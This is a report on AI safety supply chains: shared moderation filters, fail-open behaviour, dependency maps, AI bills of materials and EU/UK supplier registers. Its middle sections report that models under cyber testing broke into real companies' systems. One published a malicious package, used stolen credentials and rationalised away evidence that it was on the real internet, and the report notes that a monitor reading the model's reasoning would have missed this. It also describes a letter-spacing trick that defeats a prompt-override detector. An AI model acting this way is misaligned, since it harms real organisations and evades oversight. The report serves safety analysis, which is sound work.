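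Lowering the threshold catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless ones. Neumann and Singh describe a user who tells a workplace chatbot that they feel overwhelmed. An outside service classifies this as a mental health crisis, the chatbot responds as if it were an emergency, and the employer receives a formal report.

A threshold suits only the version of the classifier it was chosen for. OpenAI warns in the documentation for its moderation service that it keeps updating the underlying model and that customers who set their own thresholds may need to adjust them. Suppose a question about an overdose scores 0.62, and the clinic's vendor diverts anything above 0.5 to a nurse. If the same question scores 0.45 after an update, it goes straight to the chatbot, although neither the clinic nor the vendor has changed anything. Other customers with the same threshold start missing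 the question on the same day.

Products that share a filter also share its blind spots. In July 2024 the security company Robust Intelligence found one in Prompt Guard, a small open model from Meta that detects attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. Removing the punctuation and putting spaces between the letters raised the success rate of such attempts from less than 3% to nearly 100%. An attacker could discover this on a laptop and use it against any product that relied on the model. Meta has since released a newer version, but it helps only the products that are updated to use it.

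Suppose 100 products receive the same dangerous message, and each product's filter misses 2% of such messages. If the filters are unrelated, about two products let the message through. If all 100 products share one filter, there is a 98% chance that they all block the message and a 2% chance that they all let it through. The average number of failures is two in both cases, but an attacker can keep rewording the message. After about 50 attempts on average, one version gets past the shared filter and works on every product.

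In practice, a filter's miss rate depends heavily on how hard the sender tries to evade it. The Allen Institute for AI reported in 2024 that its open guard model, WildGuard, cut the success rate of attacks on a chatbot from 79.8% to 2.4%. Researchers at the security company Mindgard and Lancaster University reported in 2025 that attacks using altered characters and words got past six protection systems, including Microsoft's and Meta's, in some cases every time. Current filters may do better, but a vendor's figure for ordinary traffic is a poor guide to how well a filter stops a determined attacker.

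Counting the products that share a filter is harder. Download counts are public for open models, and a detector of explicit images was the most downloaded model in the Hugging Face data described earlier. But one download may serve many products or none, and the counts don't include products that use a moderation API instead.

### When the filter does not answer

Microsoft's documentation for its Azure OpenAI service describes a filter that fails open. If the filter is down or cannot finish in time, the request goes through unfiltered, and the response contains an error message where the filter's results would normally be. A clinic that wants to fail closed has to check every response for that message and withhold any that contain it.

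When a separate moderation API doesn't respond, what happens next depends on the customer's own code. By default, OpenAI's standard Python library waits up to ten minutes for a reply and retries twice before it reports an error. If the programmer hasn't written code to handle that error, the request stops and the user gets no answer, so the application fails closed by accident. Few products can keep users waiting that long, so a programmer will probably set a much shorter limit and must then decide what happens when it runs out. Recording the error and carrying on takes only a few lines of code, and it makes the application fail open.

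OpenAI's toolkit for building agents runs the input check and the agent at the same time by default, which reduces delay. If the check flags the message, the toolkit stops the agent, but the agent may already have used a tool, for instance to send an email.

### One test environment, four developers

Evaluators often test a model's hacking skills with a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model must break into a simulated company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. For these tests, developers switch off the hacking classifiers that their public products use, so preventing real harm depends largely on the test environment.

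In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs, out of 141,006 reviewed, in which a Claude model entered real systems belonging to three organisations. All six involved the test environment of Irregular, an outside evaluation company. Anthropic had told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the environment was connected to the internet.

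In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its simulated target and found a real company with the same name online. It obtained passwords and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. A third model, which Anthropic had not released, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

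Other developers then reported similar cases.

| Developer | Public disclosure in 2026 | What its models entered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | A real website with the fictional target's name |
| Meta | 5 August | Another company's systems |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies' systems |

Meta blamed a misconfiguration by the tester, according to a BBC report relayed in Attack of the Fanboy's *Meta says AI hacked another company's systems during testing*. In Constantin's *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (2026), Irregular confirms that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. Constantin argues that the incidents therefore have less to do with four developers losing control of their models than with how they managed a supplier.

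Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* focuses on the exercise with the duplicated name. The model played an assistant to a dishonest employee who wanted data from a production database. Irregular's engineers had checked that the fictional company's name was not in use, but they missed a little-known real domain that used it. The instructions gave the simulated target's internal addresses, and most runs stayed inside the simulation. In a handful, the model targeted the real site. Irregular says these incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Its monitoring tools were little help because the models were supposed to be hacking.

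Irregular traces the whole issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different fictional scenario in each incident. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if the shared fault was the open connection and only one scenario had the unlucky name. The dates also differ. Constantin places the events in May, but the first three incidents Anthropic disclosed go back to April, and in September it disclosed a fourth, from January, in an environment built by the same partner. Outsiders cannot settle the matter, and a critic quoted by The Record complained that nothing in Irregular's post was "falsifiable by an outside reader".

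Anthropic shares responsibility with Irregular. It attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says that either could have caught it by checking the connection or reading the logs. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on "a single layer of defense", the configuration of the environment. In a fault tree with the top event "a model under test can reach real systems", the misconfiguration was a cut set with one member, meaning it was enough to cause that event by itself.

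The models' own restraint was too unreliable to serve as a second layer. Anthropic reported in its later assessment that Mythos 5 had explained away strong evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the run with clearer evidence, its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic also found that its newer monitors that block actions as they happen would reliably have caught the incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. A monitor that relies on a model's explanation can therefore repeat the model's mistake.

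### The tests stop

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious records. It soon restarted the internal ones. On 31 August it announced that outside partners were testing again, but didn't say when they had resumed. Reuters quotes Anthropic as saying that the pause on external tests lasted "several weeks", which from these dates was at most 39 days. Irregular's other customers lost evidence too. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular paused the evaluations in which OpenAI's models had reached the internet.

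Anthropic did not name a substitute for the outside tests. It used the time to search the records of its internal evaluations for similar problems, move its riskiest hacking tests into stronger isolation and build a classifier that stops a model when it tries to escape. These steps make testing safer but do not measure what a new model can do. For several weeks, Anthropic therefore had to judge its unreleased models' hacking skills mainly on its own tests, which it had also paused at first.

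A second source of outside evidence was interrupted at about the same time. On 25 July the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, began testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which it had deliberately given internet access to download tools. According to The Record, Mythos 5 posed as invented people online, slipped harmful code into a real software project and tried to trick developers with phishing emails. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. It then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most of its testing only around 1 October.

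These were separate accidents, but both happened because models without their usual classifiers had access to the internet. Anthropic now asks partners that run such tests to block internet access by default, check that the block works before each evaluation and monitor every run live. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that no connection exists. Some tests will still need internet access, because real attackers have it.

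In October the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary advice on the same problem, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It tells operators to have a shutdown policy for when a monitor is down or someone has tampered with it, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. A test run under such a policy would fail closed, whereas Azure's content filter fails open.

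### One tester or several

Developers share testers partly because few organisations can do the work. Sundeep Bhimireddy of the startup Von counts Irregular, METR and Apollo Research among a handful with the necessary skills, according to Antena 3's *Un mic startup israelian, în centrul incidentelor*, a Romanian report based on CNBC's. He says developers want outside tests because they do not want to assess their own work. The same report says Irregular has about 35 employees. Irregular says it often has only 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, so an inexperienced newcomer could easily make worse mistakes.

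A shared tester also makes results easier to compare. If two models attempt the same exercise under the same conditions, a difference in their scores probably reflects a difference between the models. A shared tester can also pass warnings between developers. Anthropic told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and two days later Irregular told OpenAI that its models had been involved in a similar one. With separate testers, OpenAI might have had to discover the problem itself.

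Separate testing organizations could still produce comparable results by following the same guidance, without sharing a network configuration. Government institutes in a ten-member network that includes Japan, Kenya and the European Union have been working on common methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they completed their first guidance document in July.

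A tester with many clients is also an attractive target. METR (2026) reports that attackers stole one of its API keys in March and probed its systems in May. The key gave access only to public models, and METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information. A stolen key would be much more dangerous if it gave access to several developers' unreleased models with reduced safeguards.

An outside tester can still depend on the developer for evidence and for permission to publish. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report, Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, say that Anthropic removed nothing and they changed none of their conclusions. But they based the review solely on Anthropic's own report. Anthropic has promised METR much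 wider access for the investigation of the Irregular incidents, including to transcripts and staff. Five testers hired on restrictive terms would provide less independence than one that can see the evidence and publish freely.

Using several testers makes losing all outside testing less likely but makes a model escape more likely. Suppose each tester independently has a 5% chance per year of an accident that lets a model out and halts the tester's work. With one tester, the chance of an escape and the chance of losing outside testing are both 5%. With three, the chance that all of them have an accident during the year falls to about 0.01% (0.05³), but the chance of at least one escape rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). Extra testers are therefore useful mainly if their environments are secure.

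This calculation also assumes that a developer keeps using its other testers when one has an accident. Anthropic instead suspended external cyber tests of all its unreleased models while it put new safeguards in place, so a second partner would have been idle too. To keep some outside testing going, Anthropic would have needed a quick way to verify that another partner's environment was sealed, but it introduced that check only after the halt.

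## Mapping dependencies from public evidence

An outsider who wants to know how many products rely on one filter or one tester usually cannot read the contracts between the companies, but can map the dependencies from public news reports, press releases, technical papers and documentation. The mapper first decides whether each node stands for an organisation or a component, and what an arrow between two nodes means. The mapper then collects documents, extracts the links, merges different names for the same thing and measures the resulting map.

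### A map drawn by hand

*Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu and colleagues, 2023) maps datasets, models and applications, with arrows leading to each one from whatever its makers needed to build it. By 16 March 2023 the map had 262 components from 63 organisations, joined by 356 arrows. The researchers found the components by hand, required a public source for each fact and had a maintainer check every change. They chose components that were prominent, influential or typical of a larger class, and did not aim for completeness because Hugging Face alone already held more than 150,000 models.

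A map of components can reveal a shared origin that a map of organisations would miss. In March 2023 the company Together released a chatbot model and a moderation model for it. Bommasani and colleagues list GPT-NeoX as the parent of the chatbot and GPT-JT as the parent of the moderation model. But GPT-JT comes from GPT-J, and the research group EleutherAI trained both GPT-J and GPT-NeoX on the same collection of text, The Pile. A defect in The Pile could therefore affect both the chatbot and the moderation model. A map of organisations would show only that Together relies on EleutherAI.

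Tracing dependencies is useful in both directions, as it is in the car industry. A manufacturer can trace a faulty batch of brakes forward to the cars that need recalling, and when several makes of car fail in the same way, investigators can trace the fault back to a shared part. Bommasani and colleagues note that the US road safety regulator has recalled more than 390 million cars since 1966, but they doubt that anyone could reliably warn everyone downstream of a poisoned AI dataset.

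Many of the arrows were missing. The entries for GPT-4 and Claude listed no parents because their developers had disclosed so little. The researchers wrote "unknown" when a fact must exist but they could not find it, and "none" when they looked for something, such as monitoring, and found no sign of it. Readers could easily misread "none", because a product with that label may have a monitor that its maker never mentions in public.

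### From 36 developers to 37,472 links

Cen and colleagues automated the mapping of links between organisations. They started from 36 developers of large models, including OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral. For each developer and each month since November 2022, their software searched Google for pages that combined the developer's name with words such as "partnership", "investment" or "licensing". It also ran searches on TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance. A language model then read every page twice, listed the pairs of organisations that the page connected and copied the supporting passage. It later labelled each link with a status, a direction and a type, such as supply or investment.

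This produced a dataset from more than 13,000 documents, running to October 2026. Cen and colleagues removed irrelevant and unclear entries, which left 15,406 names. They then merged different spellings and parts of the same group, counting DeepMind as Google, for example. This reduced the list to about 9,700. Finally, they dropped every organisation that appeared in fewer than three of the extracted relationships, leaving 4,520.

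The filtered map has 37,472 links but fewer separate relationships, because Cen and colleagues merged reports of the same type of link between the same two organisations only if they fell in the same month. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI appears in all 48 months, so it accounts for at least 48 links.

### The best-connected organisations

Cen and colleagues rank the organisations by several standard measures. The first four rows of the table use only supply links, and the last row uses all types of link.

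| Measure | Meaning | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Degree | Number of direct links to other organisations | Google 426, Microsoft 331, OpenAI 311 |
| Betweenness | Share of the shortest routes between other organisations that pass through this one | Google 0.072, Microsoft 0.051, NVIDIA 0.048 |
| PageRank | A score that rises when high-scoring organisations have arrows leading to this one | OpenAI 0.033, Microsoft 0.028, Google 0.027 |
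| SpringRank | Position in an order chosen so that arrows mostly run from higher to lower | TSMC 1.60, Groq 1.41, Crusoe 1.25 |
| Cross-community degree | Number of neighbours outside the organisation's own cluster | Google 574, OpenAI 496, Microsoft 459 |

A few large companies lead most of the rankings. SpringRank is the exception because it measures how far upstream an organisation is, so suppliers of chips and computing power come first and government buyers come last. An organisation can rank low on this measure and still be important. Hugging Face, where a great many users get their models, was among the six lowest when Cen and colleagues considered only links that involve models, presumably because it receives models from so many developers.

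PageRank is harder to interpret. An arrow for supply runs from the supplier to the customer, and PageRank is based on incoming arrows, so customers with important suppliers score higher. This is probably why NVIDIA, whose chips most of the others use, has only a third of OpenAI's score. Where the language model labelled a link as a one-sided dependency, the arrow runs the other way, from the user to the supplier. SK Group, for instance, has an arrow to NVIDIA because it uses NVIDIA's software in its chip factories. Anyone tracing a failure downstream through the whole dataset would have to reverse these arrows first.

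Even supply arrows can mislead when they are joined up. Cen and colleagues count the organisations within two steps downstream of each supplier, and Google, NVIDIA and Amazon each have slightly more than 1,000. One two-step route runs from OpenAI to ByteDance to TikTok. ByteDance uses OpenAI's models, but it supplies TikTok with its own video generator, which could keep running if OpenAI failed. The route also omits Microsoft, which provides OpenAI's models to ByteDance through Azure. If Azure's filter failed, the route would not show that ByteDance might be affected.

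Cen and colleagues treat the organisations with the most links between clusters as those whose failure would most affect the network. The evidence for this is weak. About 55% of all links run between clusters, so an organisation with many links will almost inevitably have many of this kind. The ranking also counts lawsuits, investigations and security incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, although these do not in themselves show that one organisation depends on another.

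### Eighteen equal companies

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which competition authorities use to judge how concentrated a market is, adds up the squares of the companies' shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

If n companies have equal shares, H is 1/n, so 1/H is the number of equal companies that would give the same H. Authorities normally use shares of sales, but Cen and colleagues use shares of links. For computing power and hardware, H is 0.054, which is equivalent to about 18 companies with equal shares of the links, although 740 companies appear in that part of the map. The equivalent is about 28 companies for models, 38 for data and 51 for the network as a whole.

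Computing is therefore the most concentrated part by this measure, which fits what is known about chips and clouds. The number 18 should not be taken literally, because it depends on how often the press mentions each relationship, with each new month of mentions adding a link. Also, if each link counts towards the shares of the companies at both ends, a monopolist selling to 739 customers would have only half of the total, and H would be about 0.25, the same as for four equal companies. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would show more concentration.

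They also conclude that concentration is rising over time, but only one of the two measures supports this. Since the end of 2023, the best-connected tenth of companies has tended to hold a growing share of the links, but 1/H has also tended to rise, which means that H has fallen.

### How far to trust a link

About 80% of the links rest on one document, 12% on two and 8% on three or more. One good document can be enough. A Munich court did find that OpenAI had infringed copyright, for example, though the finding appears only once in the data for January 2026. Having many documents does not guarantee accuracy. The dataset has 31 documents on NVIDIA's planned investment in OpenAI in February 2026, and some give the sum as up to $100 billion while others give roughly $20 billion.

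Cen and colleagues checked the language model's work by comparing 50 randomly chosen links with their sources. For 45 links, they confirmed the page title, both names, the type of relationship and its status. They could not check four others, for instance because the page was gone, and one had the wrong status. One known error in 46 links is a good result, but the sample is so small that the true error rate could be as high as about 11%.

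The check did not cover the direction of the arrows, so a reversed arrow could show a supplier as a customer. The second reading of each page offers limited protection against such mistakes, because the same model processes the same text and may make the same error twice.

Checking recorded links also cannot show how many are missing. In a May 2025 talk, early in the project, Sarah Cen said that confidentiality clauses hid many details. She and her colleagues were also finding that a company's press release might describe a deal differently from its filing with the US financial regulator. They used only public sources so that the gaps would show which disclosures new rules might require.

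Other gaps come from the search, which was in English, ran from San Francisco and could not get past most paywalls. Yahoo Finance, TechCrunch and VentureBeat together supplied about 45% of the extracted relationships. These outlets cover funding rounds and partnerships, and are unlikely to report which login service a filter vendor uses.

In the same talk, Cen showed a cartoon in which all modern digital infrastructure rests on a small project that one person in Nebraska has maintained since 2003. The map is badly suited to finding such a project. It includes only organisations that appear in at least three extracted relationships, and a supplier with one link on one page will normally appear in two, because the language model processes each page twice. The minimum is a sensible precaution against organisations that the model has invented, but it removed more than half of the organisations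 from the map. The published dataset still includes them, so it is a better starting point for finding obscure suppliers.

### Connected or critical

An organisation's number of links is a poor guide to what would happen if it failed. Suppose a map shows five organisations: the clinic, the software firm that built its assistant, the vendor of its input filter, a login service and a model hub. The other four download models from the hub. The vendor and the firm both supply the clinic. The login service supplies the vendor, whose filter will not check a message until the service confirms which customer sent it.

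| Organisation | Direct links | Betweenness, ignoring arrows | What happens to the filter if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model hub | 4 | 2 | Keeps working from a saved copy |
| Filter vendor | 3 | 0.5 | Stops |
| Clinic | 3 | 0.5 | Has no messages to check |
| Software firm | 2 | 0 | Keeps working |
| Login service | 2 | 0 | Stops |

An organisation's betweenness here is the number of pairs of other organisations whose shortest route runs through it, with half a point where two routes are equally short. The hub ranks first on both measures, yet the filter can run without it for months. The login service and the software firm have identical scores, but only the login service can stop the filter. If the clinic's application fails open, the login service is a single point of failure for the filter, and neither measure shows this.

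The hub's position depends on whether the vendor kept a saved copy, which the map does not show. Without one, an outage at the hub could stop the filter too, but the map's links and scores would be the same either way.

The real data show the same mismatch. Among links about AI chips, NVIDIA has 238, AMD 69 and TSMC 52, although NVIDIA and AMD both depend on TSMC. TSMC in turn depends on ASML, which is not in the top five. Among links about AI security, an industry alliance comes first with 202, twice as many as Anthropic in second place. Most of the alliance's links are probably memberships, and few products would stop working if it dissolved.

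High scores are still useful to a regulator with time to inspect only ten suppliers. The regulator could reasonably start with the best-connected ones, because a company with hundreds of customers can do widespread damage when it fails, even if each customer recovers quickly. A clinic that wants to protect one filter instead needs to know what would stop working without each link.

### What a map of safety measures would need

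Cen and colleagues label some links as concerning safety, but the label describes the subject of a relationship, such as research on controlling AI systems, and does not identify a filter or monitor that needs the link to work. A map of safety measures would need at least three more facts about every link: which function relies on it, what can replace it, and how long the replacement takes. The entries for the invented example might look like this.

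| Link | Function that relies on it | Replacement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub to filter vendor | Getting new versions of the filter | The saved copy | None |
| Login service to filter vendor | Checking each message | A second service, not yet set up | Six hours |
| Filter vendor to clinic | Diverting risky messages to a nurse | Another vendor's filter, once tested | Three weeks |

With these facts, a mapper can estimate how long a failure would leave patients without the measure:

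g = d + s − b, or zero if the result is negative.

Here d is the time to notice the failure, s the time to switch to the replacement, and b the time the measure keeps working without its supplier. Suppose the login service fails, existing logins stay valid for one hour, and the vendor needs half an hour to notice and six hours to switch. The filter is then out of action for g = five and a half hours. With the hub, b has no fixed limit and g is zero.

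Public documents seldom give these times, but outages sometimes reveal them. OpenAI's report on the disruption of 23 July 2026 showed that its image moderation depended on another company's network, and showed how long full recovery took. Outages are better evidence of reliance than press releases, but they provide it only for suppliers that have already failed. If a mapper finds nothing about a replacement, the right entry is "unknown", because the vendor may have an unmentioned second login service, which only its own records could confirm or rule out.

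## Dependency registers and bills of materials

A vendor's records can fill many of the gaps in a public map. The clinic would need both a bill of materials, which lists components, and a dependency register, which records reliance on suppliers. The filter's bill of materials should name its base model, so that the clinic could compare it with the base models of its assistant and monitor. The shared host belongs in the register because it is not part of the filter.

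Missing records have already made one problem impossible to trace in full. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion samples used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Cesarano and Monperrus note that nobody could list all the other generators derived from the dataset.

### What the two formats can record

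Most bills of materials use one of two formats. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, and OWASP, a software security non-profit, maintains CycloneDX. Both were first made for ordinary software. CycloneDX added fields for AI models in 2023, and SPDX did so in version 3, released in 2024.

| What a buyer may want to know | Where SPDX 3 puts it | Where CycloneDX puts it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A "descendantOf" link to another model | "Ancestors", under "pedigree" |
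| Training data | A "trainedOn" link to a dataset | "Datasets", in the model card |
| How someone collected the data, and its known biases | "dataCollectionProcess", "knownBias" | Mostly free text about the dataset |
| Weaknesses of the model | "limitation", "safetyRiskAssessment" | "technicalLimitations" |
| Test results | "metric", "metricDecisionThreshold" | "performanceMetrics" |
| Whether the list is complete | "completeness", for each link | "aggregate", for each group of parts |

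The decision threshold in SPDX would be useful for a filter. If the vendor records that it tested the filter at a threshold of 0.5, the clinic can ask for a new test when the threshold or the model changes. The last row also matters, because a vendor that leaves out a dataset but marks the list as complete gives the clinic a reason to stop looking.

CycloneDX can also list the outside services a product calls and name their providers. But neither format has a standard field for what an application does when a component stops responding, so the clinic cannot learn from them whether its application fails open.

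*Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025), a paper by the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, advises developers to record the version, origin and hash of each data source, and every processing step. It treats each filter as a separate element of the supply chain, with its own dependencies and update schedule. An attacker who controls a filter could disable it for chosen users while it looks normal to everyone else. The clinic should therefore ask for a list of the filter's dependencies as well as the assistant's.

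Governments have begun to publish guidance on bills of materials. In July 2025 India's computer emergency response team extended its guidelines on software bills of materials (SBOMs) to AI models. A month later the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding each component's hash to the minimum contents of an SBOM.

### How complete real lists are

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, generated lists for 97,940 models on Hugging Face, all those with more than 100 downloads. They used an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page and writes a CycloneDX file. The tool also scores the file out of 100:

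score = P × Σ Wᵢ × (fields filled in category i ÷ fields in category i).

Wᵢ is the number of points for a category, and P is a penalty that lowers the total when important fields are missing.

| Category | Points | Average share filled |
|---|---|---|
| Fields the format requires | 20 | 100% |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Name, version, licence and description | 20 | 82% |
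| Model card | 30 | 20% |
| Links to code, papers and files | 10 | 68% |

The average score was 54.3, and no list scored above 68.7. The average overstates how informative the lists were, because it counts required fields such as the serial number and format version, which every file had. Only 39% of the lists named a dataset, 17% gave technical limitations and 10% had anything on safety risks. Nearly all had a description, but all except 211 of these were placeholders.

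The tool probably caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 lists had an entry for intended use, although many model cards on Hugging Face have a section on it. But publishers' habits also matter. Where a page cited a paper and declared a dataset, 49% of the lists included technical limitations, compared with 7% where it did neither.

The score is also a poor guide to shared dependencies. None of the fields that Erfan and colleagues report on is specifically for the base model, so a high score would not mean the clinic could find the ancestor its three models share. The 269 lists with the top score include some for ShieldGemma, a guard model from Google, but a buyer of a filter built on ShieldGemma would still have to look elsewhere for the base model.

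A list can name every part correctly and still omit how the parts depend on each other. Cesarano and Monperrus call these unlisted dependencies undeclared couplings. For example, an application may look for the exact word "unsafe" in a guard model's reply. If an update makes the guard model write "high risk" instead, the application may let every message through, even though both parts are listed and working.

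They also point out that training cannot be repeated exactly, so a hash does not prove that a developer trained a model as the list describes. One remedy is to write the list during training. AIBoMGen, a tool described by Erfan and colleagues, records the datasets and their hashes as training runs and then signs the result. This makes it harder to omit or embellish details later, but whoever controls the training machine could still falsify the record.

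### The register that EU banks keep

Finance has the most developed system of dependency registers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for digital services. Firms use standard templates to link each contract to its supplier and to the function that relies on it.

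For functions that the firm considers critical or important, the register also lists the subcontractors behind the service, numbered by their distance from the firm. It records how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether the firm has a plan for leaving, and what would happen if the service stopped. A map of safety measures would need nearly the same facts.

Article 29 makes the firm think about concentration before it signs a contract for such a function. It must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether it already relies on the same supplier or a closely connected one. It must also weigh alternatives and consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would leave it unable to monitor the service. A clinic under a similar rule would have had to ask where the filter and the monitor run before buying them. (DORA also prescribes terms for the contracts themselves,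 a subject for "Contracts and the power to withdraw access".)

Firms found the register hard to fill in. In 2024 the EU's financial supervisors held a voluntary rehearsal with about 1,000 firms. Only 6.5% of the registers the supervisors analysed passed all 116 quality checks, although half of the rest failed fewer than five. The checks looked for faults such as missing entries and invalid company identifiers, so a register could pass them all and still omit a supplier.

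### From thousands of registers to 19 companies

Under Article 31, the supervisors combine the registers to see how many firms use the same supplier, which a single bank's register cannot show. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the first round. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, and its counterparts for banking and insurance collected the registers and assessed each supplier's systemic importance, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. Reliance through subcontractors also counts, so a cloud company can qualify as critical partly because of firms that have no contract with it. The supervisors then notified the suppliers, considered their replies and published the result in November 2025.

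ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs* (2025) names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, the data-centre company Equinix, several telecoms companies and the financial data supplier Bloomberg. Designation puts a company under direct oversight, and supervisors examine how it manages risks to its services.

None of the 19 is a specialist AI company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Marc Andries, who directs the joint oversight, said in December 2026 that AI companies were interested in joining and would probably meet the criteria, but he gave no date, according to CNA's *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*. Some designated groups, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, do develop models. A bank therefore has a designated supplier if it uses OpenAI's models through Azure, but not if it buys them directly from OpenAI.

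The list also omits Cloudflare, a network company whose outage disrupted ChatGPT and many other services on the day the supervisors published the list. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) argues that some companies outside the list could meet the criteria. It adds that supervisors might reach suppliers further upstream by examining how designated companies choose their subcontractors.

The UK has a similar regime but gives the decision to the government.

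| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Who designates | The three financial supervisory authorities | The Treasury |
| Who oversees | The same authorities | The Bank of England and two other financial regulators |
| Suppliers designated | 19 | 9 |
| Specialist AI companies | None | None |

The UK's first four designations of critical third parties (CTPs), covering Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, took effect on 13 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *HM Treasury Designates Four Critical Third Parties to the UK Financial System*. The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs* lists the next five as BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. Five of the nine companies are also on the EU's list. The UK regulators oversee only the services that matter to the whole financial system, and the government expects the number of designations to stay small.

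Both regimes aim mainly to keep financial services running, which can happen even when a safety measure has failed. If a bank's chatbot relied on a filter that fails open, such as Azure's, it would stay available while the filter was down, and a supervisor who looked only at availability would find little wrong. The European Central Bank plans to examine whether banks could keep or restore critical functions after losing a cloud supplier, according to Libnanews' *Banks*. A safety regulator would also have to examine whether the safety checks are restored along with those functions.

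A register of contracts would also miss some AI components. If the clinic's filter vendor downloaded its base model for free, it probably has no continuing service contract with the developer, and so nothing to enter. DORA's register would then show the host but not the base model, while a bill of materials would usually show the base model but not the host.

People can also be part of a safety measure, such as nurses at an outside agency who answer the messages that the filter diverts. The European Banking Authority issued guidelines in September 2026 that cover suppliers of non-digital services, and Mondaq's *Beyond Outsourcing* reports that firms may be able to combine the guidelines' register with DORA's. An operator could then see the software and the staff behind one function in the same place.

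### An entry for the clinic's filter

A register for AI safety measures could start from the function, as DORA's does, and take the base model and version from the bill of materials. The clinic's entry for its input filter might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety function | Diverts risky messages to a nurse |
| Supplier | Filter vendor |
| Sub-suppliers | Cloud company, login service, model hub |
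| Base model and version | Base-8B, version 2.1, with its hash |
| Host | Host H |
| Behaviour when unavailable | Application fails open after two seconds |
| Replacement time | Three weeks, for another vendor's filter |
| Last failover test | None |

In a failover test, staff switch off a component and watch what takes over. Nobody has done one here, so the entries for replacement time and behaviour when unavailable are only what the software firm believes.

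The clinic can't tell from this entry alone whether the three systems share any parts. To find shared parts, it needs the links for all three in one table, with one row for each link.

| Part | Upstream |
|---|---|
| Assistant | Chat model |
| Filter | Risk model |
| Filter | Host H |
| Filter | Login service |
| Monitor | Alert model |
| Monitor | Host H |
| Chat model | Base-8B 2.1 |
| Risk model | Base-8B 2.1 |
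| Alert model | Base-8B 2.1 |

If a database holds these rows in a table called "links", a short SQL query finds every part that at least two of the systems share.

```sql
WITH RECURSIVE chain(system, part) AS (
  SELECT part, upstream FROM links
  WHERE part IN ('Assistant', 'Filter', 'Monitor')
  UNION
  SELECT chain.system, links.upstream
  FROM chain JOIN links ON links.part = chain.part
)
SELECT part, COUNT(*) AS shared_by
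FROM chain
GROUP BY part
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1;
```

The query starts with the three systems and follows their links upstream until there are no new parts to add, then counts how many of the systems depend on each part. It returns two rows, one for Base-8B 2.1, which all three systems share, and one for Host H, which two share. These are the two common causes in the clinic's fault tree.

The result depends on what vendors disclose. If the filter vendor does not name its base model, the count for Base-8B falls to two. If the monitor's vendor does the same, Base-8B disappears from the result. The database also treats "Base-8B 2.1" and "base 8b v2.1" as different parts, so vendors should identify the base model by the hash of its original files, not the hash of the fine-tuned filter. DORA handles the same problem with supplier names by requiring a standard identifier for each company.

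A regulator could run the query over the registers of many clinics, much as EU supervisors combine banks' registers. It might find that a thousand filters with different names all derive from one guard model.

### The case against registers

AI suppliers are also closest to entering such a system in finance. Mondaq's *UK Designates First Technology Providers Under The Critical Third Parties Regime* reports that in January 2026 the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee recommended that the Treasury designate the AI and cloud providers critical to finance. The committee later welcomed the first four designations and said that the government might need to add specific AI firms. Designation would bring large suppliers under oversight, but someone would still have to require operators to keep entries like the one for the clinic's filter.

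Cost is the most obvious objection. Judging by the 2024 rehearsal, even banks with compliance departments struggle, and a clinic has no such department. But much of the work is getting answers from vendors. A filter vendor with 500 customers could send them all one standard file instead of answering the same questions 500 times. A rule could also cover only measures whose failure might injure someone, just as the UK oversees only systemic services.

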